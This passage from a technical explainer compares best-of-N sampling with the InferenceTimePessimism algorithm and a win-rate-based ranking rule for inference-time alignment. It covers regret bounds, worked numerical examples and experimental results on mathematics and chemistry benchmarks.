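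For example, suppose the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.001 and N is 100. If all of the error falls on a response with probability 1 percent, the reward model can overrate that response by $\sqrt{0.001/0.01} \approx 0.32$. Say its true reward is 0.4 and it scores 0.72, while half of the reference model's responses have a true reward of 0.7 and are scored correctly. Best-of-100 draws the overrated response 63 percent of the time and loses 0.3 in true reward each time, for an average loss of 0.19. For N = 1,000, the worst case is a response ten times rarer, which the reward model can overrate by 1 with the same mean squared error.

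With a smaller N, the samples are more likely to miss the response a method needs. For any N up to about $1/\varepsilon$, Huang and colleagues construct a problem on which every method that uses N samples has a regret of at least about $1/N$ for this reason. The larger of $1/N$ and $\varepsilon\sqrt N$ is smallest when N is about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, and the regret is then about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and constants ignored, this gives 100 samples and a regret of 0.01. The earlier lower bound for all methods is proportional to $\varepsilon$, or 0.001 here.

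In the theorem, N is fixed before the problem is chosen, so the result rules out any formula that sets N from the error and the coverage alone. A developer who can tune N on the actual task might still do better.

Best-of-N reaches the ideal rate, up to a logarithmic factor, if the comparator's largest density ratio is about the same as its average one. This happens when every answer is either right or wrong. The best comparator then samples only from the reference model's correct answers, and if 20 percent of answers are correct, it makes each of them five times as likely.

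### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues propose the InferenceTimePessimism algorithm, in which a parameter $\beta$ sets the target policy and the samples are used only to approximate it. In best-of-N, N determines both the target and how many samples are drawn. The target in InferenceTimePessimism is the optimal policy under a pure chi-squared penalty, which gives each response $y$ the density ratio $w(y) = \max\{0, (\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$.

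The algorithm has three steps.

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average weight of these responses is 1.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M = (R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$ is the largest weight any response could have, and return the first one accepted. If N draws all fail, return one further draw regardless of its score.

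The third step is rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another.

Suppose six responses score 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $R_{\max} = 1$. To find the threshold $\lambda$, the algorithm first assumes that every response gets a positive weight, so $\lambda$ is the mean score minus $\beta$, or 0.3. The lowest score is below that, so the algorithm drops it and recalculates, which gives $\lambda = 0.34$. The score of 0.3 is now below the threshold, and dropping it gives $\lambda = 0.35$. The other four scores all exceed this value. The largest possible weight is $M = (R_{\max} - \lambda)/\beta = 0.65/0.2 = 3.25$.

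| Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance | Share of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 8% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 1.75 | 54% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 3.25 | 100% | 54% |

The last column assumes that new responses follow the same distribution as the first six and that the algorithm keeps drawing until it accepts one, which takes 3.25 draws on average.

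If the score of 1.0 is a mistake and that response is worthless, the penalty gives poor protection. The average true reward is 0.28, compared with zero for best-of-six and 0.33 for picking one of the six at random. The developer can't tell from six samples that a response is rare. If the developer instead draws 6,000 responses, and the overrated one appears once while the other five scores are equally common, the threshold falls to about 0.23. The overrated response still has the largest weight, 3.9, but it makes up only 0.06 percent of the final answers, and the average true reward is 0.56. Best-of-N on the same 6,000 responses would return the worthless one.

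The algorithm relies on how often responses appear and never calculates a density ratio from the model's probabilities, so it avoids the numerical problems that χPO has with long responses.

In the example at the start of this section, $\beta = 0.04$ gives a target policy that returns an excellent response 98.5 percent of the time and the worthless one 1.5 percent of the time. Its true reward is 0.79, slightly above best-of-N's peak of 0.76, and doesn't fall as the developer adds more samples.

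### The guarantee and its cost

With enough samples, the regret has the same three parts as in the χPO theorem:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2} + \beta\, C^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ makes the bound proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$, which matches, up to a constant, the lower bound for all methods. As with χPO, $\beta$ needs tuning in practice.

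The number of samples must be at least a constant times $(R_{\max}/\beta)\log(R_{\max}/\beta\varepsilon)$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $C^{\pi^*} = 4$, the recommended $\beta$ is 0.025, and the formula gives about 270 before multiplying by the constant. Any method with this guarantee must have the dependence on $1/\varepsilon$. Best-of-N at its theoretical optimum uses fewer samples, about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, but has a worse bound.

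Rejection sampling also works for the KL-penalized policy, but the number of draws it needs grows in proportion to the largest density ratio, which can approach $e^{40}$, or about $10^{17}$, at $\beta = 0.025$.

Huang and colleagues say that the algorithm's performance "does not degrade with N". They prove the slightly weaker result that, for a fixed $\beta$, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so more computation can't push the regret above it. They concede in a footnote that quality can still fall as N grows if it started out better than the bound. The bound can also be loose, especially if $\beta$ is so small that $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ is large.

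Like the chi-squared penalty, soft best-of-N has a stable limit as N grows. This method, analyzed in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025), picks one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). At a fixed temperature, it approaches the KL-penalized policy. This limit may be worse than the chi-squared penalty's, however. In the opening example, even the best temperature gives a true reward of only about 0.70 in the limit. Aminian and colleagues found that smoothing the selection reduced the damage from a large N when the reward model was weak.

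### Experiments on mathematics and chemistry

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, harder problems from MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used five base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion. They generated about 20,000 responses for each prompt, then ran both methods on random subsets.

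With the smallest reward model, OASST, best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K rose then fell as N grew, while the reward model's score kept climbing. InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy rose and levelled off. With ArmoRM, the largest reward model, best-of-N often kept improving. On one problem examined closely, ArmoRM scored every wrong answer below the best correct one, so a larger N could only improve accuracy.

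The next table gives the relative change in accuracy for Mistral-7B when both methods could use up to 8,192 samples. A change of 100 percent means accuracy doubled.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion | −12 ± 2% | +4 ± 2% | −20 ± 8% | +10 ± 7% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +22 ± 2% | +25 ± 2% | +47 ± 9% | +46 ± 8% |
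| Llama, 3 billion | +58 ± 2% | +57 ± 2% | +133 ± 12% | +130 ± 12% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +64 ± 2% | +53 ± 2% | +102 ± 10% | +91 ± 9% |

The paper has 44 such comparisons across four base models. InferenceTimePessimism did better in 28 of them, though many of these leads were smaller than the margin of error. The results depend strongly on the reward model. With the two smaller reward models, InferenceTimePessimism did better in 20 of 22 comparisons and tied in one, but with the two larger ones it did better in only 8 of 22.

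These comparisons favour InferenceTimePessimism, because they use its best $\beta$ but leave best-of-N at 8,192 samples, well past its peak when the reward model is weak. Huang and colleagues say that the two methods perform about equally once N is tuned as well. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring, for which their theory predicts that a tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. In practice, InferenceTimePessimism lets a developer use a large N without knowing where best-of-N would peak, but $\beta$ needs tuning instead. Performance was fairly stable across a range of values of $\beta$, though avoiding overoptimization entirely usually required some tuning.

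Hsu and colleagues propose Best-of-Tails, a method that adjusts how cautiously it selects a response for each prompt. It chooses a penalty between KL and chi-squared based on how the prompt's scores cluster near the top. They report better results than with a fixed cautious or a fixed bold strategy. Because the method chooses the penalty from the scores alone, it can't directly detect whether the high scores are wrong.

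### Measuring win rate instead

Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the case against best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that a numerical true reward often doesn't exist. Outside tasks with checkable answers, people only compare responses, and benchmarks report how often one model's response beats another's. They therefore measure a policy by its win rate against the reference model, which is the probability that its response has the higher true reward, with ties counting as half.

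They also replace mean squared error as the measure of the reward model's accuracy, because multiplying every score by ten can change it greatly without changing which response best-of-N picks. They instead use the pairwise error $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward about which of two reference responses is better. A reversed ranking counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as one half.

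With these measures, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if N is well chosen. Sriraman and Block prove that its regret is at most of the order of

$$N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})},$$

and that no method can do much better in the worst case. Here $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the average of $\max\{0, z-M\}$ under the reference model. It measures how much of the comparator's probability exceeds $M$ times the reference model's, and it is zero if no density ratio is above $M$.

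Much of the reversal comes from the change in how error is measured. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the effect of a squared error using an average density ratio, which a chi-squared penalty controls. When the error is a plain average, capping the largest density ratio is enough to control its effect, and best-of-N caps that ratio automatically. The first term still grows with N, so best-of-N remains vulnerable to reward hacking under this measure too.

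### A penalty that ignores the size of scores

Sriraman and Block remove that vulnerability by replacing the chi-squared penalty with $R_{\max}\,\mathcal{E}_M$. A response adds nothing to this penalty until its probability exceeds $M$ times its probability under the reference model. Beyond that point, raising its probability further adds at least as much penalty as it could gain in reward. The best policy therefore raises the highest-scoring responses to $M$ times their reference probability and drops the rest, so it samples from the reference model's top $1/M$ of responses by score.

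In practice, the developer draws $N$ responses and picks one at random from the top $N/M$, without rejection sampling. With the six responses above and $M = 3$, the responses scoring 0.7 and 1.0 are picked with equal probability. The regret is at most on the order of $\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + 1/N$, so for a fixed $M$ extra samples only improve the bound. Like $\beta$, $M$ needs tuning.

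Their Proposition 2 shows that for any factor $c > 1$, there is a problem on which the chi-squared policy's win-rate regret is at least $c$ times this rule's, even with the best $\beta$. The following numbers fit their construction for $c = 5$.

| Response | Reference model | True reward | Score | Top tenth | Chi-squared, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Good | 9.9% | 1 | 0.1 | 99% | 91% |
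| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 1% | 9% |

The top-tenth rule has a win rate of 94.1 percent, close to the maximum of 95.05 percent. The chi-squared policy reaches only 86.3 percent, and best-of-N with the best N reaches 90.6 percent. The bad response scores ten times as high as the good one, so the chi-squared policy gives it ten times the weight. The top-tenth rule uses only the ranking and gives both the same weight.

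According to the proof sketch, even a slight score advantage for the bad response causes the problem, but the construction needs a large one. If the good response scored 0.9 instead of 0.1, the ranking would be the same and the chi-squared policy would have a win rate of 94.0 percent. Replacing each score with its percentile among the samples would remove most of the disadvantage in this example.

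The chi-squared policy also has the lower expected reward here, 0.91 against 0.99. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, because the reward model's mean squared error is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large for the guarantee to be informative.

### What depends on the measure

The papers agree that best-of-N gets worse when N is too large, and that setting the amount of regularization separately from N solves this. They disagree about whether a well-tuned best-of-N leaves room for improvement and which penalty is best. The answers to those two questions depend on how success and error are measured.

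A small pairwise error doesn't imply a small squared error, or vice versa. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can still have an arbitrarily large squared error, because its scores may be on the wrong scale. A model can also misorder many pairs of responses with nearly equal true rewards while its squared error stays tiny. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee small regret in expected reward.

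Win rate is the natural choice when only comparisons are available, but it doesn't measure how much better or worse a response is. If a policy gives dangerous advice once in a thousand answers, its win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, however dangerous the advice. Expected reward can reflect the full harm if someone can put a number on it.

The theory for win rate also gives weaker guarantees for many common benchmarks, which compare a model with a strong outside model such as GPT-4. Sriraman and Block extend their results to that case, but the reward-error term grows by a factor of $L$, the largest ratio between the outside model's probability for a response and the reference model's. $L$ can be extremely large for long responses.

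When answers are either right or wrong, the choice of measure makes no difference, because the win rate against the reference model equals one half plus half the gain in accuracy. So the experiments on mathematics and multiple-choice questions can't settle the dispute. Huang and colleagues expect their method to help more when graders judge whole proofs instead of final answers, but they didn't test this. Their only experiment with open-ended responses used 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2 and was too noisy to distinguish the two methods. Sriraman and Block report no experiments.
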